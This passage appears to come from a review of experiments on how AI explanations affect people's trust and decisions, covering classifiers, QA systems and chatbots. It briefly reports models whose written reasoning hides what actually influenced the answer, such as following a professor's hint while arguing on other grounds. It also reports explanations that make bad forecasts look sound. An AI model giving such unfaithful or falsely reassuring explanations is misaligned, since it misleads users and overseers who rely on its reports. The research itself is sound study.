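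To vary the tone, the researchers added words such as "might" and "perhaps" or "definitely" and "clear" without changing the argument. People reported an error in 50.4% of flawed texts with a hesitant tone, 47.0% with a neutral tone and 40.5% with a confident tone. A confident tone seems to hide some errors, though agreement and trust in the system hardly changed. These figures cover only flawed texts. If confident wording also leads readers to report fewer errors in sound texts, it may make them less suspicious in general rather than worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

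People who missed an error gave average trust ratings of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while those who reported one averaged 1.99. Noticing an error probably lowers trust, but people who already distrusted the system may also have been more likely to report errors. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

These results come from moral judgements about pictures, and GPT-4 wrote both the reasoning and its flaws as instructed. The experiment therefore tests how people check an argument, but doesn't show whether they can trace a process.

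### Where checking is not enough

A model's written reasoning can contain an error even when the answer is right. Lee and colleagues used language models to label the steps in reasoning texts, mark the faulty ones and trace the links from each step to the final answer. In the texts of three reasoning models, 79.6% of the faulty steps had no link to the final answer, often because they belonged to an abandoned line of reasoning. Another 6.0% led to a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A reader who rejects an answer at the first mistake will reject many good answers. To avoid this, the reader has to work out whether the argument still depends on the faulty step, which the text can show even if it doesn't show what the model computed.

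A sound argument, however, can hide what influenced the model's answer. As in the hint tests, a model may follow a professor's opinion and then argue for the same option on other grounds. If that argument is valid, checking it won't warn the user that the model may also follow the professor on a later question when the professor is wrong. This hardly matters for an arithmetic problem that a reader can verify, but it matters much more to a practitioner deciding whether to deploy the model.

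Asking people whether they understood the model doesn't measure tracing either. *ReTrace* (2025) compared plain reasoning text with two visual layouts. Participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the plain text, and 16 and 17 with the layouts, on questions that were easy to verify. They felt the layouts helped them better understand the model's inner workings, and one participant noticed a verification stage only in the visual version. But they had learned how the text was organized, and nobody tested whether the model's computation was organized the same way. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise asked people whether the reasoning helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People can sincerely say yes after following a clear argument, even if the model reached its answer another way.

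## Decision experiments with text classifiers and question-answering systems

Between 2018 and 2024, several research groups gave people a machine's answer, sometimes with an explanation, and measured how often the people reached the right answer. Most of the machines sorted things into categories, one looked up short answers in Wikipedia, and none was a chatbot. The results seem to conflict largely because the studies differed in how accurate the machine was compared with the people, and in whether the explanation contained anything that could show the machine was wrong.

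### A machine much better than its users

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to spot fake hotel reviews. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the rest. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, a simple older design that adds up one learned weight per word. It classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Because it only adds up weights, colouring the ten words with the largest weights gives a fairly faithful picture of what it used, although the colours didn't show whether each word counted towards "genuine" or "fake".

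Eighty people saw each version of the display, and each person judged 20 reviews.

| Display | Reviews judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Machine's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and highlights | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the machine is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights seem to help a lot here, but almost all of the final score can come from accepting more labels. People who saw the label and highlights accepted 78.7% of the labels. Someone who accepted labels at that rate without any idea which were right would judge

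0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71%

of the reviews correctly, and the real figure was 72.5%. Highlights on randomly chosen words also made people accept more labels (73.4%) than they did with no highlights. Accepting every label would have scored 87%, better than any of the groups, so in this experiment anything that makes people more compliant counts as help.

People also had trouble interpreting the accuracy statement. They accepted more of the machine's labels even when the statement falsely gave its accuracy as 50%. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that this meant "5 out of 10 times".

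### People and machines of equal skill

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that nearly all earlier experiments had used a machine that was more accurate than the people it assisted. Explanations had brought people closer to the machine's accuracy, but the machine alone would have done better. To test whether explanations could help a person and a machine do better together than either could alone, they chose test items on which the two were about equally accurate.

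Two of the tasks were deciding whether beer reviews and Amazon book reviews were positive or negative. The third used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. For all three, the researchers trained versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, which here only chose among given answers. The model was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 LSAT questions. People in a pilot had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. Participants learned after every item whether they had been right. For the reviews, bonuses started at 90% accuracy, which participants could not reach by always copying the model.

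About 100 people worked under each condition. One group had no help, and another saw the machine's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, in one of three arrangements:

- an explanation of the machine's answer only
- explanations of its top two answers, so that people also saw the case against the first
- an adaptive version, which explained one answer when confidence was high and two when it was low

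For the reviews, the explanations were LIME highlights, and one additional group saw passages a researcher had picked by hand. For the law test, the researchers adapted or wrote short arguments because no automatic method could produce decent ones.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the machine 84%. People who saw the machine's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights for that answer scored 88%. The pattern was similar on the other two tasks. People with a machine did better than either alone, and no kind of explanation improved scores significantly over showing just the machine's answer and confidence.

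The flat average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law test, explaining the machine's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers either way. The book reviews are an exception to this pattern, which Bansal and colleagues state as a general result. When the machine was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer made people about 5% more accurate than showing them only its confidence. Most people could see the machine's mistakes on the books without help, and they may have learned from the feedback to ignore the machine. Of the participants whose comments the researchers sampled, 30% said they mostly ignored the machine on the books, compared with 23% on the beers and 11% on the law test.

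The confidence figure was also unusually useful on its own. In each set of reviews, seven of the machine's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. People who saw the figure already knew roughly where to be careful, so the highlights could add little. This also helps explain why the adaptive version did no better. It made people disagree more with low-confidence answers, but 18 of those 25 answers were right, and disagreeing more often helps only if people can pick out the seven wrong ones.

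People still liked the better-written explanations. On the beer task, 70% of participants who saw the adaptive version with hand-picked passages called the machine's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the machine's confidence, though the first group was no more accurate.

### Evidence that a reader can check

Explanations helped most clearly in a task where people mostly didn't know the answers themselves. González, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, used a system that answers factual questions by finding passages in Wikipedia and copying a few words from one of them. The questions came from Google searches. Online workers without special knowledge accepted or rejected 40 answers each, gaining 15 cents for accepting a right one and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Half the answers were wrong, so accepting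 everything would have scored 50%.

Some people heard the answers, as they would from a voice assistant, and others read them. Each of the seven groups had 75 people. Everyone who got an explanation also got the system's confidence.

| What people got with the answer | Spoken | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | not tested |
| Confidence | 68.1% | not tested |
| Confidence and the sentence containing the answer | 75.6% | 74.7% |
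| Confidence and the whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Confidence and a dense one-sentence summary | 71.3% | not tested |

The best form of explanation changed with the medium. On screen, the whole passage did best. Read aloud, it took 30 to 40 seconds and was no longer significantly better than confidence alone. The single sentence, which took about 15 seconds, did best with listeners, who can't jump back to check a detail. The summary lasted as long as the sentence but contained more facts and did worse, so duration alone doesn't explain the difference. The passage's on-screen advantage over the sentence is small enough to be due to chance. The experiment shows more firmly that long explanations lose much of their value when people have to listen to them.

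These explanations also helped people reject wrong answers, unlike the highlights on the beer reviews. People accepted 40% of the wrong answers when they heard only the confidence figure, 34% with the spoken sentence and 30% with the written passage. González and colleagues think the results differ from those for the beer reviews because one good passage can settle a factual question, whereas a highlighted phrase such as "the smell was delicious" isn't enough to tell whether a review is positive, since the reviewer may go on to call the taste awful.

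Two features of the design make the explanations look better than they would in ordinary use. The researchers removed questions that the system answered correctly but with a passage that didn't support the answer, so every right answer came with supporting evidence. Also, no group saw confidence alone on screen, so the written explanations could be compared only with a spoken baseline.

Some passages still misled people. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua and showed a sentence about his birth and religious order. The sentence never mentions adoption, but many people accepted the answer because he is a saint. Cases like this, where the evidence made an answer plausible without confirming it, accounted for 60% to 65% of the questions that often misled people. In most of the others, the passage shared many words with the question.

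### Why an example can expose a mistake

A highlight display shows the input and how much weight the model gave each word, but not the correct answer. Readers can catch a mistake only if they know the task well enough to recognize that a weight is unreasonable. An example can show the correct answer for a similar case and whether the model got that case right.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested both forms of explanation on two tasks. In one, people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 from a table of details such as age, job and education. In the other, they guessed a person's profession from a short online biography. The systems were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. People first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with the system's prediction.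 Half of the cases came with LIME weights, shown as bars for the table and coloured words for the biographies. The other half came with two similar cases from the training data, each showing the system's prediction and the true answer.

The system was right on 10 of the 16 cases, or 62.5%. People alone got 61% on the income task and 60% on the biography task. With LIME weights they got 61% and 64%, and with examples they got 71% on both tasks, better than people or the system alone.

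| Final decisions that were right | LIME weights | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 114 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| System wrong | 16 of 78 | 34 of 78 |

Weights and examples worked equally well as explanations when the system was right. In the 78 cases where the system was wrong and people saw weights, they answered 31 correctly on their own but only 16 after seeing the weights, which contributed to the drop. With examples, the number of correct answers fell only slightly, from 38 to 34.

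Most of the successes with examples came from the 23 of 78 cases in which the system had also been wrong about both of the similar cases. People got 20 of those 23 right, but only 14 of the other 55, about the same rate as with weights. The system was never wrong about both examples when its main prediction was right, so two wrong examples were never a false warning. Participants noticed this warning easily, and it sometimes persuaded them to drop a wrong opinion that they shared with the system. Nearly balanced weights for and against the prediction were also a hint that it might be wrong, but hardly anyone noticed.

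Examples also helped people learn about the task. One participant noticed that a biography the system had labelled "teacher" mentioned the same sort of sophisticated art venues as the two examples, both about professors. The colours on the text, however, led some people to read less. One said the display led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue".

This explains why examples have worked less well in other experiments. Lai and Tan showed people one genuine and one fake review without the machine's predictions for them, so people could not see where the machine went wrong. An experiment by Wang and Yin, which Chen and colleagues discuss, used only examples that the system had classified correctly and found no advantage. Examples from the training data would have the same problem if the model had memorized that data, because it would classify them all correctly and people would see no errors.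 A developer would have to draw the examples from cases that the model had not trained on.

The experiment had only 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning. Thinking aloud probably made them more careful than usual. Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Participants' preferences were a poor guide to their performance, since seven of the 11 who preferred the weights did better with the examples.

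### Choosing a task worth helping with

People took about 17 seconds over a beer review, and it is fair to ask why they would want a machine's help at all. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, argue that many experiments use tasks on which explanations could never matter. They propose five conditions:

1. People in the real world want the output and act on it.
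2. The inputs are ones that the system would actually meet in use.
3. The task takes people noticeable effort, or they are bad at it.
4. Something undesirable can happen when the decision is wrong.
5. The model is good enough to consult but not so good that it can work alone.

Of 53 datasets used to study explanations of text systems, 17 met the first three conditions. After judging the risks and checking data quality, the researchers recommended four. One popular dataset failed the second condition because it gives the system a professional fact-check of the claim it is supposed to check. The fifth condition must be retested whenever models improve. Some judgements are rough because the researchers estimated effort mainly from text length.

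They then ran an experiment on one of the four, in which people with legal or administrative backgrounds decided whether a statement agreed with a confidentiality agreement, contradicted it or wasn't covered by it. The system was Flan-T5-3B, a 2022 language model the researchers had trained further for this task. People had between 90 seconds and seven minutes per case and could choose to see the model's answer and confidence.

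Under that limit, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone in every version, by 9.6 to 18.5 points on F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers conclude that the model's answers, with or without explanations, don't let people work faster without losing accuracy. But every version included both the time limit and the model's help, so the experiment didn't directly compare how long people take with and without that help. In a very small separate test without the model, four of five people judged a long agreement correctly.

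Explanations didn't close the gap. When the model was right, people were right 84% of the time without an explanation, 87% with highlights and 86% with influential training examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 27%, 15% and 15%. That looks like the pattern on the beer reviews, but the model was seldom wrong, so the second set of figures rests on few cases. People also answered both before and after seeing the highlights. They corrected 11 wrong answers where the model had been right, but changed 18 right answers to wrong ones, 15 that matched the model's answer and three that didn't.

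Some of the model's recorded errors may not have been errors. One of the researchers rechecked 29 cases that the model had supposedly got wrong and changed the official answer in 11 of them. If that is typical, experiments that count how often people catch a model's errors may be scoring some correct judgments as wrong.

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues think it would be better to send people only the cases that the model is likely to get wrong. They estimate that this would cut the reading time for their test set from 123 hours to 14, but it requires a program that can spot those cases. Their best program found 30% of them, and adding the highlights as input made such programs worse.

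### Repeats with newer models

Two of these experiments have close counterparts with recent models, and the results differ. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used the law test again, with a model that was right 60% of the time.

| Help | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
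| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations improved both columns and brought people to about 72% overall, above the model's own 60%. Bansal and colleagues had hoped for this result but did not find it. The expert's explanations still did little for wrong answers compared with probabilities. A good argument about a logic puzzle may simply help people solve it, and that benefit would not carry over to tasks where the reader can't check the argument. On predictions of income and reoffending, *From Text to Trust* (2025) found no significant change in accuracy or overreliance when people saw analysis written by a language model.

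*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) repeated the two tasks of Chen and colleagues with 14 language models in place of people. On incomes, four models matched the order in people's results, with examples first, no help second and weights last. Nine swapped two neighbouring conditions, and one had a tie. This support is weaker than it sounds because people's scores with no help and with weights differed by only half a point, yet swapping those two counts against a model as much as failing to put examples first. On biographies, the models did so well without advice that explanations could do little to improve their scores.

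Lai and Tan had suggested telling people why the highlighted words in the reviews matter, and *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) used language models to generate such reasons. One generated reason was that fake reviews use prominent place names, while genuine ones give details that a reader could verify, such as the size of the bathroom. There is no official list of correct reasons to check these against.

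## Decision experiments with language model answers

A chatbot usually explains its answer without being asked, whereas a text classifier returns only a label unless someone decides to add an explanation. If someone asks ChatGPT whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, it typically answers yes or no and then gives a paragraph of supporting figures. A developer can remove or shorten that paragraph, add links or change its tone, and several research groups have tested how such changes affect people's decisions.

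### How sure readers are, and how sure they should be

A language model computes a probability for each possible answer, which is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right. Users normally see only the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the information in these probabilities reaches users. Each of 301 people read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. The researchers chose a mix of questions on which the model was confident and questions on which it wasn't, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

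To score the estimates, they sorted them into bands, such as 80% to 90%, and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |average estimate in band b − share of answers right in band b|,

where n_b is the number of estimates in the band and N is the total. A reader who gives 90% to ten answers, six of them right, is off by 30 points. With GPT-3.5, people were off by about 29 points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated the models.

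Someone can overestimate the chance that each answer is right and still rank the answers well. The second measure therefore tests ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would score 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version stated only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. People were more confident in an answer when the text was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

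Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, so a chatbot's wording could in principle convey its doubts. The models wrote sure, somewhat sure and unsure versions regardless of their actual probabilities. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the probability, people's estimates were better on both measures. This was a simulation, since nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose hedging was consistently accurate.

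Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs a better one, which these people mostly didn't have, though outside an experiment they could look it up.

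### Supporting details, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 participants each answer eight two-option factual questions using responses from "Theta", a made-up chatbot that was wrong half the time. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Each participant saw all four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves, and they never learned whether their own answers were right.

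| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

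Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points, multiplying the odds by about 1.8, but raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than 5 points. People who saw explanations were therefore slightly more accurate than people who saw only the answers. Links also raised acceptance of right answers, but they lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

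Whether explanations or links work better depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 72% of questions correctly using explanations alone and 69% using links alone. The two would work equally well with a chatbot that was right about 75% of the time. A chatbot that is wrong half the time makes explanations look worse than they would in most everyday use.

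People rated the explanations almost the same whether the answer was right or wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how well the response justified its answer, they gave 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. With links alone, the ratings were 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones.

The effect of the links is surprising because people seldom used them. Participants opened a link in only 22% to 28% of cases, depending on the type of response, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people finished with the right answer only 37.0% of the time even if they had opened a link, compared with 24.2% if they had ignored the links and 19.5% if there were none. This comparison may overstate the benefit of opening links, because people who do so are probably more careful anyway. All the links were real and mostly led to accurate pages, which is not always true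 of a chatbot's sources.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which contradicts its claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

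In a smaller study in the same paper, sixteen people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations to be an at least partly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this. These participants opened links far more often, about 64% of the time, perhaps because a researcher was watching.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and then writes its answer from them, so links can also show where the answer came from. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to 30 questions. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages, while the other drew on only partly relevant passages or only on the model's memory. The workers chose which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with an explanation added. The explanation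 listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a passage, or showed how much of the topic the answer covered.

Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them. The gain is large, but the explanations nearly revealed which answer was better, since the weaker one came with a notice saying, for example, that it "has no traceable origin". Perhaps more strikingly, workers still failed to prefer the better answer in 135 cases. Some dismissed sources as irrelevant to matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film, and others preferred the answer that was clearer or gave more practical advice. Six of the 21 workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the totals reflect the habits of very few people.

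Nobody in this study had to act on an answer, so the trust ratings can't be compared with decisions. The ratings are still more informative than most because they compare two answers, which shows whether participants trusted the better one more.

### Visual puzzles and law questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. One was the recent repeat of the law test, in which a language model's explanations helped people more than an expert's did. The other two used visual puzzles, in which people work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options.

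In the first experiment, 27 people each solved up to 16 puzzles. For each puzzle, they first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and could change their own, and finally saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had mattered most.

| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
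|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The system's answer raised people's accuracy but not their confidence, and the explanation raised only their confidence. That rise was only a fifth of a point, and some of it may come from having more time to think, because no group got a third look at the puzzle without an explanation. People also used the answers poorly. The screen showed that the system was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by copying it.

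In the second experiment, 100 people in five groups of 20 each solved ten puzzles. Four of the groups had help from a system that was right on six of the ten. People without help got 24.6% right, and the groups with help got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. When the system was wrong, people who saw a written explanation still found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the system's probability for each option. The gap is large, but recovery from the system's errors did not differ significantly across the groups (p = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, and Cohen and colleagues chose the ten puzzles separately for each group to get six right answers and four wrong ones. The group with explanations may therefore have had harder puzzles to recover on.

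The law test gave the opposite result. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions, again with a system that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the system's answers got 48.5% right, less than if they had copied them. With explanations from ChatGPT-5, people got 72.5% right, and their recovery from wrong advice rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. Chance does not easily explain such a large gain in accuracy, even with groups this small. The recovery result is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic, 22.30, for both measures. Two different measures are very unlikely to produce identical values, so one is probably a copying error.

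Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the task, because an argument in words helps with a problem in words but is hard to apply to a grid of shapes. This is plausible, but the explanations also differed. For the law questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option, while the puzzle explanations argued only for the chosen answer. When the system picked the wrong option in the law test, people could therefore still read a comment on the right one, which may have mattered as much as the task being in words.

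Probabilities were little help in the law test, where people who saw them got 47.0% right. The model often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether that answer was right or wrong. The researchers got these figures by asking ChatGPT-5 how confident it was in each option, not from the probabilities that a model computes internally.

The paper first appeared as *The Persuasion Paradox*, and its argument changed along with its title. The earlier version focused on the puzzles, where it said explanations did worse than probabilities. It warned that explanations can increase confidence and reliance without improving decisions, and sometimes while making them worse. It also recommended selective automation, which accepts the system's answer when its top two probabilities are far apart and otherwise leaves the choice to the person. The later version treats the differences between forms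 of help on the puzzles as inconclusive and concludes that the best form of help depends on the task. It also makes clear that no separate group tested selective automation. The 69.5% figure comes from applying the rule to answers that the probability group had already given.

The revision is an improvement, since the clearest effect in the paper is a benefit from explanations. But the comparison between tasks still uses small groups of students, and the paper includes no calculation of how many people the study needed to detect a difference.

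On each task, the group with the best score also had the highest average trust, at 4.54 out of 5 for probabilities on the puzzles and 4.45 for ChatGPT-5's explanations on the law test. The differences in trust were not significant on either task, and among the lower-scoring groups, higher trust did not always accompany higher scores. On the law test, the group given probabilities had slightly higher trust than the group given the expert's explanations (4.00 against 3.80) but scored 8.5 points lower.

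### Persuasive wording and prose about numbers

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persuasive prose wins people over more. They split 320 people into eight groups of 40. Half the groups predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. For each task, one group saw no explanation, and the other three saw a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive one. After each of 20 decisions, people learned whether they had been right.

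The researchers had expected more persuasive text to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups (p = .44). Reliance rose, but it rose most with the neutral explanation, the only one that differed significantly from the prediction alone. With the extremely persuasive text, reliance rose less and people took longer to decide, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off.

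In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones, which may be why the extra reliance didn't improve accuracy. Marusich and colleagues report no trust ratings for these decisions, but they did ask how confident people were in each choice. The link between confidence and accuracy was about the same with every kind of text.

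An explanation could add very little in these tasks. A student's age, study time and absences do not determine whether the student passed, and the reader could already see them in the table.

Few lay users can interpret a list of SHAP values, so developers have started asking language models to turn such lists into paragraphs. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these paragraphs help. A program forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 described its SHAP values in prose. The same two language models stood in for human readers and made all 2,730 judgments about forecasts for 60 weeks.

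| Task for the stand-in readers | Right without the prose | Right with the prose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how far off a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changed inputs alter the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge a new forecast after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

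None of the differences in the first four rows is significant. The figures are also noisy, since readers without the prose had the same information in the first two rows but their scores differed by more than 3 points.

The second experiment included a placebo, a paragraph about a different week. Readers' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no paragraph, 3.95 with the paragraph about the right week and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence, although the increase for the placebo was just short of statistical significance (p = .051).

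The most worrying result is in the last row of the table. The researchers made forecasts unreliable by altering the record of past electricity use, for instance by making it far too low for a cold season. The paragraphs described the resulting SHAP values as if they made sense, and readers given those paragraphs missed more of the bad forecasts. Their accuracy halved, but their confidence hardly changed (3.82 without the prose and 3.89 with it), so the bad decisions could not be detected from the confidence ratings. This is a good reason to run the same test on people, but it is not evidence of how people would respond.

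### What lets a reader catch a wrong answer

The results may depend on whether readers can check the answer for themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* deliberately removed that ability by having high school graduates judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each group had 25 people, and each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. The last column is calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

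| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% |

False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 47% with the answer alone, 42% with reasoning text and 44% with one-sided explanations. It was lowest, at 41%, when the explanation argued both for and against the answer. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that reasoning text and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them and increase false trust. The groups were too small for differences of a few points to mean much, but reasoning text seems to have helped people accept right answers without making them much more likely to accept wrong ones, so an explanation can be useful even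 to people who can't solve the problem themselves.

I think a better distinction is whether the text contains something that looks different when the answer is wrong, and whether the reader can see it. Links could lead to a page with the true figure. A contradictory explanation contained population numbers that didn't fit its conclusion, and the law-test explanations included comments on the right option even when the system had chosen another. The paragraphs about electricity use read just as smoothly when the data were corrupt. In the first experiment, extra length didn't indicate whether an answer was right, but it made readers more confident.

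Feedback can make up for some of this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The chatbot argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the researchers measured whether it could persuade people in the fifth. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently helpful chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, which was not a significant difference, so four conversations of bad arguments had evidently not made them more wary.

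However, the people who predicted incomes and exam results also got feedback after every decision, and explanations still didn't make them more accurate. The two experiments required different skills. Jones and colleagues tested whether people could tell a good adviser from a bad one, which people can learn from a few corrections. The people predicting incomes and exam results had a single adviser that was right about 70% of the time, so they had to work out which of its answers to reject, and they couldn't learn that from its track record.

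## Experiments that combine or contrast explanations

If an explanation reads the same whether the answer is right or wrong, a second one might help readers tell the difference. A counterfactual could show what a highlight leaves out, a source passage could contradict a fluent written explanation, and an argument against the answer could balance one in its favour. Researchers have tested only some of these combinations on people.

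### Choosing a second explanation

In the disease-risk experiment, people drew conclusions that the charts and counterfactuals did not support. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) based a design method on this finding in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*. A designer lists what an explanation conveys and what readers are likely to read into it, then adds a second explanation to address the difference. They rejected two simpler remedies, a full list of disclaimers because it would be too long to read, and free exploration of the model because people may not look in the right place.

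The second explanation, called the complementary explanation, should meet four criteria. The table applies them to "The service was not good", with "not" highlighted and a counterfactual showing that "The service was good" would be positive.

| Criterion | What it asks for | This pair |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Information the highlight lacks | Met: removing "not" changes the label |
| Granularity | A broader or more detailed view | Hardly met: both concern one prediction |
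| Non-redundancy | Little repetition | Partly met: both point to "not" |
| Coherency | Enough in common for a reader to connect them | Met: same sentence, same label |

Xuan and colleagues recommend pairing feature attributions with counterfactuals, so combined explanations evidently need not differ in granularity. In their example, a model predicts a patient's heart attack risk. The attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, and the patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough. The counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that cholesterol hardly matters, but the attribution corrects that impression. They advise against pairing a counterfactual with a chart of overall feature importance, because readers would struggle to connect one patient's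 case with a general ranking.

They also propose a measure of what the second explanation adds:

information gain = H(Y) − I(X;Y).

H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, and I(X;Y) is the amount it shares with the first. Suppose a designer measures both by counting facts. The counterfactual conveys two facts, that "not" mattered and that the label flips without it. The highlight already conveyed one of them, so the gain, H(Y) − I(X;Y), is 2 − 1 = 1. The gain should be high, but the explanations should overlap somewhat, or they will seem unrelated. The symbols have exact definitions in information theory, but here they have no fixed unit, so another designer could count differently and get a different result for the same pair of explanations.

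A pair of explanations can also satisfy the criteria and still mislead. The crude classifier that labels every sentence containing "not" as negative would produce exactly this highlight and this counterfactual. Both are accurate, but together they make the classifier look even more as if it understands negation. Readers would notice the fault if they saw that it also labels "The service was not bad" as negative. But the counterfactual method wouldn't show them this sentence, because it searches only for changes that flip the label.

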